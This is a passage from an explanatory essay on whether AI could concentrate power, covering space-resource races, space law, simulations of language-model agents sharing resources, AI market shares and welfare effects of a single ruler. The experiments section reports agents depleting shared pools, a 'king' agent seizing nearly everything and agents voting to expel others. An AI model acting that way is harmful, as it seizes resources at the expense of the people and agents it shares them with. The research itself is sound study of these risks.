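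The post's author gives only about a 20% chance that someone could disguise such a project as asteroid mining, and thinks any disguise would not last long. One commenter replies that creating the technology would take a larger effort than the Apollo programme, and that nobody could hide it. Another doubts that a one-year gap would arise, because anyone with self-copying machines would start using them immediately. Davidson comments that growth on Earth might decide the contest before space matters.

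### How a race uses up the prize

A race for unowned resources can be wasteful even if nobody fights, because people compete by claiming them too early. Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Law*, model a plot that becomes more productive over time and belongs to whoever first pays the cost of claiming it. Suppose a claim costs $1,000, the plot yields $10 a year at first, the yield grows by 3% a year, and the interest rate is 5%.

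Someone without rivals would wait about 54 years to claim the plot, until its yield reached $50. Before then, the $1,000 it costs to claim the plot would earn more in interest than the plot yields. The plot would by then be worth $2,500, leaving a profit of $1,500. If many equal rivals want the plot, each tries to claim it just before the others. Someone then claims it after only 23 years, when it yields $20 and is worth $1,000, which leaves no profit.

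Unequal costs reduce the waste. If one party can claim the plot for $400 while its rivals still need $1,000, it would claim the plot when the yield reached $20, just as it would without competition. Its rivals don't make it claim earlier, so nothing is wasted. An AI that cut one company's claiming costs by 60% could therefore end the waste and give that company every such plot. As in a lopsided Tullock contest, less waste comes with more concentration. If rivals could copy the cheaper method, the race would become more equal and more wasteful.

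Anderson and Hill (1990) studied this kind of waste on the American frontier in *The Race for Property Rights*. The Homestead Act of 1862 let settlers obtain public land by living on it and farming it, which gave them a reason to arrive before farming was profitable. According to Whitney's lecture notes, *Economics 357*, premature farming destroyed much of the land's value. Some of that value survived because certain settlers were better at early farming than others, as the model predicts.

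*Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* tests the theory with over 73,000 homestead claims from five land rushes and a lottery. People raced faster when the land was better or racing was easier, which implies that they used up part of the land's value by racing for it. This is good evidence that such races are wasteful, but much weaker evidence that they are winner-take-all, since the rushes produced thousands of small owners. The law limited how much land each settler could claim, and a race in space might have no such limit.

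Whitney also notes that homesteaders helped the government secure the country's borders, though at the expense of Native Americans. A state might likewise pay companies to occupy parts of the Moon before mining there is profitable, to keep a rival out. The word "unowned" needs care, because people already lived on or used much of the land that the United States gave away, whereas nobody lives on the asteroids.

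### Hanson's colonisation race

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) extends the race to other stars. Colonists launch "seeds" towards "oases", which are places with resources, such as stars. The first seed to land owns the oasis, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to an empty one against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Each colony grows for a while, then launches its own seeds, many of which are destroyed on the way.

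Suppose a colony waits 100 years, then launches 1,000 seeds and expects two to found new colonies. If its resources double every ten years, it could instead launch 500 seeds after 90 years and expect one to succeed. Colonies that launch early only replace themselves on average, but after 100 generations their descendants are 1,000 years ahead and reach every new oasis first.

Let *x* be the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, *T* the time between them, and *G* the expected number of seeds from each colony that survive the journey. The colonists at the front are those whose behaviour maximizes *x*/*T* while keeping *G* at least 1. If *G* stayed above 1, some colonists could give up some of that growth to spread faster and pull ahead. In the long run, therefore, only one seed from each colony at the front survives on average, however many it launches, and nearly all the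 resources these colonies put into seeds go to ones that die.

Hanson's argument is about waste and welfare more than concentration. Many independent colonies share the frontier, and a way of behaving takes over, rather than any one colony. Hanson assumes that colonists have varied or changeable values, that colonies are free to act on them, and that the process has lasted long enough for the fastest to dominate. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A single power that controlled all launches could prevent the race, so the waste Hanson describes is partly an alternative to winner-take-all concentration.

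*Space races* replies that colonists might travel very long distances in a few steps, which would use only limited amounts of resources and leave few generations for selection to act on. *Relativistic Colonization* reports an argument that one solar system has enough energy and material to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. If so, less would be wasted, but control of this Solar System would matter much more, because its owner could reach all those galaxies from here. The owner might not be able to control what the probes built, since even the nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away and an order would take that many years to arrive.

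### What space law forbids

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans national appropriation of outer space, including the Moon. Governments disagree about how the ban applies to extracted material. Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková (2026) trace the dispute in *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities*. A 2015 American law promotes citizens' right to recover space resources commercially "free from harmful interference" but rules out sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg passed its own law on space resources in 2017. In 2020, an American executive order denied that space is a global commons, and the American-led Artemis Accords affirmed that extraction can comply with the treaty.

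A United Nations working group has been discussing the question since it was created in 2021. Some delegations had opposed creating the group, arguing that existing law was sufficient and that a new group could hinder innovation. Riordan and colleagues sort what governments and observers told the group in 2022 and 2023 into four possible systems, which differ in who gets access to space resources and in how they treat sustainability on Earth. *Mining beyond Earth with Space Robots* (2026) describes a shift from treaties towards national legislation that would formally establish commercial rights.

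The American approach resembles the old rule for oil and wild animals, under which people own what they capture but not the reservoir or the herd. Lueck and Miceli explain that this rule prevents a race to claim the whole stock but encourages everyone to extract too much too soon. The rule would also make a lead less permanent, since a company that mined part of an asteroid would not own the rest. But where good sites are few, protection from interference could amount to ownership. *The limits of cosmology* (2025) expects strong competition for the few sites at the Moon's poles. It argues that science would lose out first without an allocation system, and calls for one that reserves some areas for science and others for commerce.

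These rules apply even less clearly to sunlight. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes seizing power with a Dyson swarm as completely legal at present. Filling every useful orbit arguably amounts to appropriation, but no court has ruled on this. A country can also withdraw from the treaty with one year's notice. If its equipment doubled every month, a country that began building on the day it gave notice would complete twelve doublings before its obligations ended.

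### Agreeing on shares in advance

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting work early on a legal framework for claims in space. An early agreement might be easier partly because it is uncertain who will lead. Suppose two states expect the winner of a race to get 99% of the resources and the loser 1%, and each values a share *x* at √*x*. If their chances are equal, either would accept any guaranteed share above 30% instead of racing, so an even split suits both. Once one of them has a 90% chance of winning, it will accept no less than 82%.

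Countries that agreed to divide unowned resources would still have to choose a rule for doing so. Shares based on economic output would give the United States about a quarter, while shares based on population would give it about 4%. An auction would favour whoever was already rich. A lottery would avoid the race and could spread ownership widely, but the leader might then buy out the winners.

All of these rules need enforcement. Whitney notes that the American government tried to auction frontier land, but squatters scared off other bidders and bought the land at the minimum price. Similarly, a leader in space could ignore an agreed division once it was strong enough, which is another example of the commitment problem.

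### Whether the first arrival could hold on

If distant resources are easy to defend, a follower with a ninth of the resources can keep its share even against a leader with the rest. But easy defence also protects the leader's share, so the division the race produces becomes permanent. If attack is easier than defence, claiming resources first matters less, and the strongest side can take what others have already claimed.

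Sunlight may be especially hard to keep control of. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* points out that a rival can build closer to the Sun and shade the first mover's panels. A rival at a tenth of the distance needs only a hundredth of the panel area to block the same light, though its panels must survive sunlight 100 times as intense. A late arrival with better materials could take the energy without touching the first mover's equipment. This makes it less likely that several parties will each keep a share permanently, but it also means an early lead might not last.

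Rivals might act before the leader could use its advantage. *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance*, a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, considers how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of world launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. The rest of the world would then start about 6.6 doublings behind. The podcast also covers how rivals could fight back by jamming, hacking, firing lasers from the ground and striking launch sites. Such attacks would do the most damage while the leader still depended on rockets from Earth. Once its factories in space could copy themselves, destroying a launch site would do much less damage.

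A state that expected to fall permanently behind would have the same reason to attack during that period as any declining side. Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher and one of the podcast's guests, expects the United States to build the capability to dominate space but not use it. China might not want to rely on that restraint. The podcast suggests that the possibility of American dominance could shape a wider bargain between the two countries even without a race in space.

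## What AI agents and AI markets have shown so far

Most arguments about concentration concern AI systems that nobody has built yet, but existing AI provides some evidence. Researchers have run simulations in which AI agents (here, language models that choose their own actions) share a limited resource, and companies already compete for real chips, electricity and customers.

### Agents that request a limited supply

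*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied devices that share a resource such as a charging station. In each round, seven agents independently decide whether to request one unit. The system can meet between one and six requests, depending on the version of the game, and overloads if it receives more. An agent gains a point if it makes a request and the system doesn't overload, or if it holds back and the system does. Otherwise it loses a point.

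The agents ran on six language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with two agents sharing one model. The models had 124 million to 410 million parameters, small enough to run on a phone or in a car. Each model predicted how many agents would make requests in the next round, based on the numbers from recent rounds. If a model gave an 80% chance that demand would stay within capacity, an agent that fully followed its model made a request 80% of the time, and one that did the opposite made a request 20% of the time.

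Johnson switched three features on and off. When diversity was on, the agents ran on different models instead of identical ones. When learning was on, they adjusted how closely they followed their models. When group formation was on, they joined others with similar tendencies and left groups that no longer suited them.

| Agents | Overload when capacity is scarce | Overload when capacity is plentiful |
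|---|---|---|
| Identical, no learning | Lowest | Higher than for diverse agents that learn |
| Identical, with learning | Highest | Higher than for diverse agents that learn |
| Diverse, no learning | In between | Higher than for diverse agents that learn |
| Diverse, with learning | High | Close to zero |
| Diverse, with learning and groups | High, but lower than without groups | Close to zero, but slightly higher than without groups |

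Johnson calculated the first two rows mathematically. In the first, agents flip biased coins, with the odds set so that average demand equals capacity. The other rows come from 20 simulations of 500 rounds at each capacity. The ranking reverses when there is room for about half of the agents.

Identical learning agents tend to act together, so demand swings sharply. Group formation limits these swings because the seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one left on its own. A group of three still overloads a system with room for two, but not one with room for four. In a version with 15 agents, group formation reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the number of agents, and increased it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67%.

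The reversal looks less impressive after counting unused capacity. When the system has room for five requests, seven coin-flippers make five on average and overload it in 36% of rounds. The agents in groups rarely overload it, but they make only three or four requests on average, leaving one or two units unused.

Johnson also reports that in the scarcest case, with room for only one request, agents that belonged to groups and followed their models won 84.2% of the time, even though the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. Holding back during an overload also counts as a win. Only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, so at least 75.7 of those 84.2 percentage points came from holding back. The experiment therefore measures overload rather than who gets the resource, and the high win rate doesn't show concentration.

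"Intelligence" in the paper's title mostly means learning and variety, because every version with real models used the same small models. Johnson programmed the rules for forming groups and leaves open whether agents would form groups without them.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran a similar game with commercial models. When four agents shared a system with room for two, larger models such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models and 31.25% for coin flips. Mori and Johnson caution that other conditions also differed between the runs. Instructions also had a large effect. When three agents shared a system with room for one, cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds and optimistic agents in 89%.

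Asking more often did not guarantee an agent a larger share. Three agents made a request in every round and never got a unit, because the system was always overloaded. This differs from a Tullock contest, where extra effort raises a side's chance of winning, because an extra request here could overload the system and leave everyone with nothing.

### Agents that manage a common stock

Other experiments let agents use up a resource that can grow back. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, created a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose how much to catch and then talk to one another. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit. Together, the agents can catch 50 tons a month forever, but if they catch 60, only 80 tons will be left for the next month. If the stock falls below five tons,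 it never recovers.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on this game and two similar ones, about sheep on a pasture and pollution in a river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for a full year in 53.3% of runs. Most models never did. The resource lasted about four months longer on average when the agents' instructions described what would happen if everyone took too much.

GovSim measures inequality as well as survival. Across the GPT-4o runs, the Gini coefficient for the agents' total gains averaged about 0.06. With five agents, it would be 0.8 if one took everything. When a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3% and the coefficient rose to 0.28, which is still far from winner-take-all. Some of that inequality may be due to the newcomer's late arrival.

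Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models in a harsher fishing game, where agents also had to leave if they couldn't get enough to live on. When the lake could feed everyone, at least one agent lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs. When the lake gradually shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents, this fell to 20%. The rules differ too much from GovSim's to show how far models have improved since 2024. Results also varied widely between models. When fish were plentiful, GPT-5.4 Mini lasted all 12 rounds in each of its five runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), surveying earlier work, notes that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation.

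Even when fish were scarce, the average Gini coefficient in Rehm's experiment was only about 0.08. The agents usually ruined the fishery before any one of them could gain control of it.

Rehm also let agents write laws and pass them by majority vote, including laws that expelled members, so the experiment is one of the few that bear on coercion. When resources were scarcest, voters passed only 2 of 118 expulsion laws if a preview named the victims. Rehm also tested different versions of one such law, which received 8% of votes when the preview named the victim and 55% when the expulsion would happen later. Agents voted much less often for expulsion laws they had written when the preview named them among the victims.

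One law that passed expelled four of the five agents, including three that had voted for it. The remaining agent had the lake to itself and survived to the end. Majority votes very rarely led to a winner-take-all outcome like this, which gives some reason to doubt that these models would readily exclude one another, but whether they would depends heavily on what the voters can see.

### Giving one agent more power

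*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) comes closer to testing what a dominant agent would do. Four agents share a pool of up to $120, and whatever they leave doubles after each round, up to that limit. An agent earns $1 for each $3 it takes, while each $3 left in the pool earns every agent 75 cents. An agent therefore earns slightly more in the current round by taking money, but the group earns much less and has less left for later rounds.

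In one version the agents have equal power, while in another a "king" chooses last and may take everything that remains. Borah reports detailed results for six models, with five runs of up to 12 rounds for each version. When the agents were equal, five of the six models preserved the pool in every run. With a king, GPT-4o preserved it in every run, o3 did so in two of five, and the other four models never did.

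The GPT-4o-mini results show that concentration can hurt even the winner. The agent acting as king took an average of 96% of what the others had left, and the pool lasted only one round. The four agents earned $42 in total, whereas each earned $258 when they were equal. Even if the king had received all $42, it would have earned only about a sixth of that $258.

This experiment measures how much one agent takes, so it bears on concentration as well as waste. But Borah gave the king its power at the start, so the results don't show that an agent would gain such power by itself. The pool's destruction also hurt the king, which suggests poor planning more than successful power-seeking. A more capable king might take a large share every round without destroying the pool, which would concentrate the gains.

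### Auctions with and without a dominant bidder

AI agents may also compete in auctions. In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) studied a market where agents bid for the right to answer a user's question. The highest bidder pays its bid, answers the question and collects a reward that depends on the answer's quality.

Bidders have a reason to bid less than a question is worth to them. Suppose an agent expects to earn 10 cents from a question after costs and thinks its rival would earn about 3. It might bid 4 cents to keep a larger profit. If the rival could in fact earn 7 cents and bids 5, the weaker agent wins and 3 cents of value is lost.

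In theory, such mistakes can waste up to about 37% of the value. Trivedi and colleagues found a loss of only about 1% when they simulated auctions with data on how well 110 language models answered more than 30,000 questions. Using a solution chosen to make the losses large, they then compared groups of four models in which the best answers were about equally valuable.

| Bidders | Average gap between the best and second-best (%) | Average reduction in winning bid below true value (%) | Value lost (%) |
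|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar models | 7.7 | 12.3 | 0.4 |
| Four models with different strengths | 17.1 | 19.8 | 1.2 |
| One strong model and three weaker ones | 35.6 | 29.1 | 5.1 |
| Two strong models and two weaker ones | 15.9 | 22.3 | 0.8 |

A second strong bidder therefore removed most of the loss. But the study measures whether the best agent answers each question, not how concentrated the market is. If one agent gave the best answer every time and won every auction, no value would be lost. The study also assumes that users pay exactly what the answers are worth to them, so it cannot measure the harm from a monopolist raising prices.

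### Who controls the supply of AI

AI markets provide better evidence about concentration than most of these experiments because companies' market shares can be measured directly. But concentration varies across the layers of the industry, from chips and electricity to models.

| Layer | Leading share | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, a little over 60% of AI computing power (early 2026) | Google and Amazon are expanding their use of their own designs |
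| Chip manufacture | TSMC, 70% of contract manufacturing revenue (mid-2025) | Up from 62% a year earlier |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, 62% of shipments (mid-2025) | Up from 55% a year earlier |
| Computing capacity | United States, about 75% of the power of surveyed AI supercomputers (early 2025) | Companies' share up from 40% to 80% since 2019 |
| Electricity | China, about a third of world generation (2024) | Up from about a quarter a decade earlier |
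| Frontier models | No lasting leader (September 2026) | The lead changes often |

The chip design figure is an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Nvidia's share of the chips that other companies can buy is higher, because Google and Amazon keep many of their chips for their own use. These designers depend on other companies to make their chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's and Google's, and its lead is growing, according to the market researcher TrendForce.

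The leader's share alone can be a misleading measure of concentration, as in the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. Only three large companies make this memory in quantity. According to Counterpoint Research, SK Hynix's share rose from 55% to 62% in the year to mid-2025, while Samsung's fell from 41% to 17% and Micron's rose from 4% to 21%. Because Micron had become a second serious competitor to SK Hynix, concentration as measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell slightly, from about 4,700 to 4,600.

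Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated the American share of computing capacity from a survey that covered only 10% to 20% of the world total. Companies own a growing share of the hardware relative to governments and universities, although a government can still regulate or seize what is on its territory. Epoch AI has estimated that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. At that rate, a company has to keep adding capacity to maintain its share. If it owned a fifth of the total and bought nothing more, it would own only a twentieth after 14 months.

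Electricity is much less concentrated. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. An AI company may struggle to get enough power at a particular site, but no company is close to controlling the world's supply. China has the most electricity of any country, but it does not have the most advanced chips.

A company would need a strong position in every layer to control AI production. Google comes closest, since it designs chips, runs data centres and trains models, but it relies on TSMC to make its chips and buys memory from other companies. Each layer can therefore be highly concentrated while power remains divided between layers. Concentration also creates several points where a single company or government could stop production, which might tempt a state to use force or threats to control one of them.

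### Why the market might concentrate

Korinek and Jai Vipra analyse the market for frontier models in *Concentrating Intelligence*, a working paper summarised in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects*. Training a frontier model is expensive, but serving another customer costs relatively little. If training costs $1 billion, a company with 10 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while one with 100 million needs only $10. The same model can also write code, edit documents and help doctors, so a company can spread the training cost over many markets.

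In October 2024, when INET published the summary, training a frontier model already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and many forecasters expected the cost to reach billions within a few years. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta later planned to invest a combined $725 billion or so in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Few newcomers could match even a fraction of that. But four rivals are spending the money, so it is better evidence for an oligopoly than for a single winner. The $725 billion is also only about 2% or 3% of investment worldwide.

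Korinek and Vipra describe several ways an AI company's lead could grow. A better model attracts more users, whose data can help improve it further. Customers may stay with a familiar product because switching takes time and money. The most important possibility for a winner-take-all outcome is what they call an intelligence feedback loop, in which a company uses its best AI to build the next one faster than its rivals can. Large technology companies could also favour their own models or partners when they sell computing power, making it harder for independent developers to compete.

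Price competition could lead to concentration. INET reports that some observers thought the leading developers were barely covering the cost of running their models. Suppose three companies each spend $1 billion a year on training, and competition pushes prices down to running costs. Each then loses $1 billion a year, and only companies with other income or patient investors can continue. Customers benefit from the low prices at the time but might have fewer companies to choose from later.

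### Why no company has kept the lead

Despite these pressures, the market for frontier models was still very competitive when INET published its summary. By October 2024, 14 companies had produced models better than the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 19 months earlier. Over the same period, OpenAI had cut the cost of generating output by 92%.

The leading AI model has kept changing since then. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability, OpenAI's GPT-5 led in August 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead that November, and by September 2026 OpenAI led again with GPT-6 Astra. A ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis had GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place on 7 September 2026. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, five more than either of those two had scored.

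The lead can change often while power stays concentrated. If the same three companies take turns in the lead, each has to worry about the other two, but everyone else still depends on those three. The company that ranks first on a test also may not have the most customers. Unofficial reports put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in July 2026 and OpenAI's near $70 billion in September, which suggests two large rivals instead of one dominant seller.

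Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a stronger check on the leading companies. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were on average about three months behind the best models overall. If a company raised its prices sharply, many customers could switch to an open model that was only slightly behind. In September 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi reported that its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis ranking. That was about seven points behind the best models at the start of the month and twelve behind Claude Opus 5.5.

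Prices for a fixed level of ability have also fallen quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that they had dropped by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. This is strong evidence that companies find it hard to keep charging high prices for an old advance, but weaker evidence about the newest models, which may do things that no cheaper model can.

Small developers might also compete by working together. *The Wealth of Agents* (Hanjie, Jimenez and colleagues, 2026) simulated a population of developers who each built a specialised agent. None of these agents scored above 35% alone on a test of everyday tasks, but they scored 70% when a coordinating system divided each task between them. That was 12 percentage points better than the median general-purpose agent and three points better than the best one, although developers had spent several times as much on each general-purpose agent.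 But on a test that required only web search, the combined system could do worse at a higher cost.

This suggests that concentration among agent developers is not inevitable. But all the specialised agents ran on OpenAI models, so OpenAI could have raised the price for every developer at once. Many small companies may thrive in one part of the industry while depending on very few suppliers.

### What this evidence says about AGI

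In Sytsma's model of two competing blocs, self-improving AI widens the technology gap faster than rivals can close it. If this were already happening, followers should be falling steadily further behind. They have mostly kept up, and open models lag the leaders by only a short time, so today's feedback from AI to AI research is probably not strong enough to give one company a lasting lead.

This is much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI could do nearly all the research, because even a three-month delay would matter a great deal if output doubled every month. Public rankings may also understate the real lead, because companies use some models internally before releasing them.

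The agents in the experiments could request a unit, catch fish, vote or bid, but they could not build more chips, hire people or acquire weapons. Many also failed at simple planning, which AGI could do by definition. The results are therefore better evidence about the problems of giving today's agents control of shared systems than about whether a more capable agent would take everything.

Market data could give some warning if this changed. If a feedback loop began to favour one company, the lead would probably change hands less often, open models would fall further behind, and the leader could charge more for its best model or keep it for its own use. A longer lag for open models would not prove this on its own, because their developers might just have stopped publishing them. A more worrying sign would be well-funded rivals with similar numbers of chips also falling behind.

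## Whether concentration lowers total welfare

If one company or state pulled permanently ahead, people could end up better or worse off. Concentration can lower aggregate welfare, the sum of individual well-being, in four main ways. The struggle for control can use up resources, a monopolist can produce too little, poor people can lose more well-being than rich people gain, and everyone can lose the power to remove a bad ruler.

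Rivals waste resources mainly while they are competing. In a basic Tullock contest, two equal rivals together waste resources worth half the prize, but the waste stops once one of them has won for good. The other losses can continue for as long as the concentration lasts.

### What a monopolist holds back

Suppose an AI service costs $20 a unit to run, and buyers want 80 units at that price but one fewer for each dollar the price rises. Competing sellers charge $20 and sell 80 units. A monopolist earns the most by charging $60 and selling 40. It makes a profit of $1,600, while the buyers' gain falls from $3,200 to $800. The remaining $800, a quarter of the possible gain, is lost because the monopolist doesn't produce 40 units that buyers value at more than they cost to run.

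A monopolist that knew the most each buyer would pay could charge each of them that price. It would then sell all 80 units but keep the whole $3,200. If AI made such pricing easier, monopoly would reduce output less but divide the gains more unequally.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an AI monopoly in an economy with three kinds of workers: those AI can replace, such as translators; those who help build it, such as machine learning engineers; and those in neither group, such as nurses. In the model, as AI improves under competition, total output rises, translators' wages fall, and engineers' wages rise faster than output. A monopolist charges more for AI, which slows its adoption. Total output is therefore lower than under competition, but translators lose less and engineers gain less.

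Monopoly also leaves less money to compensate the translators. Under competition, a tax on the engineers could restore the translators' incomes and still leave everyone at least as well off as before AI. A tax on a monopolist's profits could not cover the translators' losses when AI first spreads, although it could later, once profits had grown. The model assumes that the monopolist makes its money by selling to others. A monopolist whose machines could make everything it wanted might have no reason to sell to anyone.

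### What an unequal division costs

Economists often measure welfare by the natural logarithm of what a person has, which makes every doubling worth the same. If ten people have 10 units each, their welfare adds up to 23.0. If one person has 91 units and the other nine have 1 each, it adds up to 4.5. If the total were ten times as large and the shares stayed the same, welfare would be 27.5, more than in the equal society.

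In that last case, the nine have 10 units each, the same as when everyone was equal. Growth makes up for the concentration because the nine gain from it too. If they stayed at 1 unit, the richest person would need 10 billion units to bring the sum back to 23.0.

How much growth it takes depends on how quickly extra units lose their value. The table compares four assumptions.

| Welfare from *x* units | Sum if all ten have 10 | Sum if one has 91 and nine have 1 | Growth that restores the sum if shares stay the same | Amount the richest needs if the others stay at 1 |
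|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 100 | 100 | None | 91 |
| √*x* | 31.6 | 18.5 | 2.9-fold | 512 |
| ln *x* | 23.0 | 4.5 | 6.4-fold | 10 billion |
| *x*/(1 + *x*) | 9.1 | 5.5 | 8.9-fold | No amount is enough |

Surveys of life satisfaction often find a roughly logarithmic pattern, but only over the range of incomes that people have today. Nobody knows whether it would hold for someone with a million times as much. The logarithm also falls without limit as holdings approach zero, which implies that no amount of growth could make up for leaving nine people with nothing. That is too extreme to take literally, but it shows why the top share alone is a poor guide to welfare, since the holdings of the poorest people usually matter more.

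### How a single ruler could leave people better off

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily but defeated a large band of roving bandits, and most people there apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson (1993) explains why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. If roving bandits take whatever they find, people have little reason to produce anything. A "stationary bandit" who controls a territory can tax the same people every year, so he gains by leaving them enough to make work worthwhile. He also gains by keeping other thieves out and paying for public goods that raise output.

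Suppose roving bandits hold a territory's income down to 10 units. Under a secure ruler, income would be 100 with no taxes and would fall by 1 for each percentage point of tax. The ruler collects the most by taxing at 50%. Income is then 50, of which he takes 25 and his subjects keep 25. Everyone except the bandits is better off, although the ruler uses force to collect his taxes.

The subjects would keep more at a lower tax rate, but the ruler has no reason to offer one. He also spends too little on public goods. He receives half of any extra income, so he stops spending once another dollar would add less than $2 to the territory's income, even though its people as a whole would gain from each dollar of spending that added more than $1.

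An equally selfish voting majority would serve everyone better than an autocrat would, because its members also earn incomes that high taxes would reduce. With the same numbers, a majority that earned 40% of the territory's market income would set a tax of about 17% to pay itself, and one that earned more than half would set no such tax. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove in general that such a majority redistributes less to itself than an autocrat does. Olson's argument therefore supports preferring one ruler to many thieves, but not to a democracy. Whether it supports concentrating control of AI depends on whether the concentration would replace something like the many thieves or something like the democracy.

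A single owner can also stop people from overusing a shared resource. Suppose each boat on a lake catches 100 tons of fish a year, minus one ton for every boat on the lake, and running a boat for a year costs as much as 20 tons of fish are worth. If anyone may fish, boats keep arriving until there are 80, and each only covers its costs. A sole owner would run 40 boats, catch 50% more fish in total, and make a yearly profit worth 1,600 tons.

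The crews of the other 40 boats lose nothing if they can earn as much elsewhere, but they might not be able to once machines do most work. Sole control also doesn't guarantee good management, since most of the AI "kings" in Borah's experiment emptied their shared pool. A sole owner is unnecessary if the lake's users can agree on a limit of 40 boats and enforce it.

Trammell and Patel point out that if large funds earn higher returns than small ones, spreading ownership wastes some of those returns. If efficiency were the only concern, the state might as well own all the capital and share the income equally. They think the main reason to keep ownership spread out would be to spread power.

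80,000 Hours lists other possible benefits of concentration. A sole AI developer would have no competitors to tempt it to neglect safety, a single world power would have no other great power to fight, and fewer people would have access to technology for making biological weapons. But these benefits come only after someone has won, and 80,000 Hours also notes that the prospect of one winner could make rivals take greater risks to avoid losing.

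### When the ruler no longer needs his subjects

Olson's ruler limits how much he takes from his subjects because his income depends on what they produce. A ruler whose machines produced everything would need his subjects even less than an oil-rich government needs its citizens.

Olson mentions that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive produced too little beyond his own needs to support a guard. A ruler with enough AI might also have no reason to exploit people. But he would have no economic reason to protect them either, and he might want the land that feeds them.

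The ruler's restraint also depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose a factory is worth $100 million and pays $5 million a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last 30 years does better by taxing it, while one who expects to last ten does better by seizing it. No court can hold him to a promise not to seize property, so people invest less even under a patient ruler. Olson notes that monarchs and dictators have seized property, refused to repay loans and debased their coins countless times.

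AI could lengthen a ruler's horizon by extending his life or by carrying out his wishes after his death. This would make seizing a productive factory less tempting, but it would also remove one of the main ways bad rule has ended, the death of the ruler. 80,000 Hours points out that a government run by AI systems might preserve a dictator's values permanently.

If a ruler needs nothing from his subjects, their welfare depends mostly on his values. Olson observes that autocrats burden society less by building palaces than by pursuing military power, prestige and territory. A ruler of the whole world would have no foreign armies to match, which could free up a lot of resources. 80,000 Hours suggests that a completely secure ruler would also have less reason to censor or torture people, though he might still do so out of spite or ideology.

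Such a ruler could be generous while giving up very little. If world output grew 100,000-fold, giving away 0.01% of it would provide ten times what the whole world produces today. This is the best reason to think a winner-take-all outcome might not be a disaster for welfare. The ruler would only need to care slightly about other people, although people who seize power may be less likely than most to care. Even a ruler who cared at first might stop, and nothing would then force him to keep giving.

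### Mistakes that nobody can correct

80,000 Hours gives the Khmer Rouge, which murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979, as an example of what unchecked power can lead to. The Vietnamese army ended its rule by capturing the capital in January 1979. Olson explains that a population rarely removes such a government by itself because each person who rebels takes the full risk but receives only a tiny part of the benefit. When such rulers do fall, the cause is often a disputed succession or a rival. A world ruler would have no foreign rival, and an AI ruler might never need a successor.

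Concentrating power in one ruler could lower total welfare by making disasters last longer, even if one ruler is no more likely to make mistakes than several. Suppose any ruler has a 10% chance of adopting a disastrous policy. With ten countries of equal size, on average a tenth of the world's people live through a disaster. With a single world ruler, there is a 10% chance that everyone does, so the expected number of victims is the same. But people in the ten countries can flee, copy a better policy from a neighbour or get help from a neighbour's army. If this ends a disaster after ten years, while a world ruler's disaster lasts a hundred, the world ruler causes ten times as much suffering on average.

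A ruler can also do lasting harm without intending any. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. The Romans accepted slavery as normal, and a secure Roman world government with obedient machines might have had little reason to reconsider it.

Trammell and Patel hope people could keep some political leverage after they stop being useful as workers, because the ability to cause destruction may remain widespread. In a comment on their essay, Jan Kulveit objects that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. He adds that if such threats did work, governments would have a reason to want fewer people moving about freely. His reply is persuasive because a ruler who fears his subjects has a motive to disarm them, and AI surveillance could make that easier.

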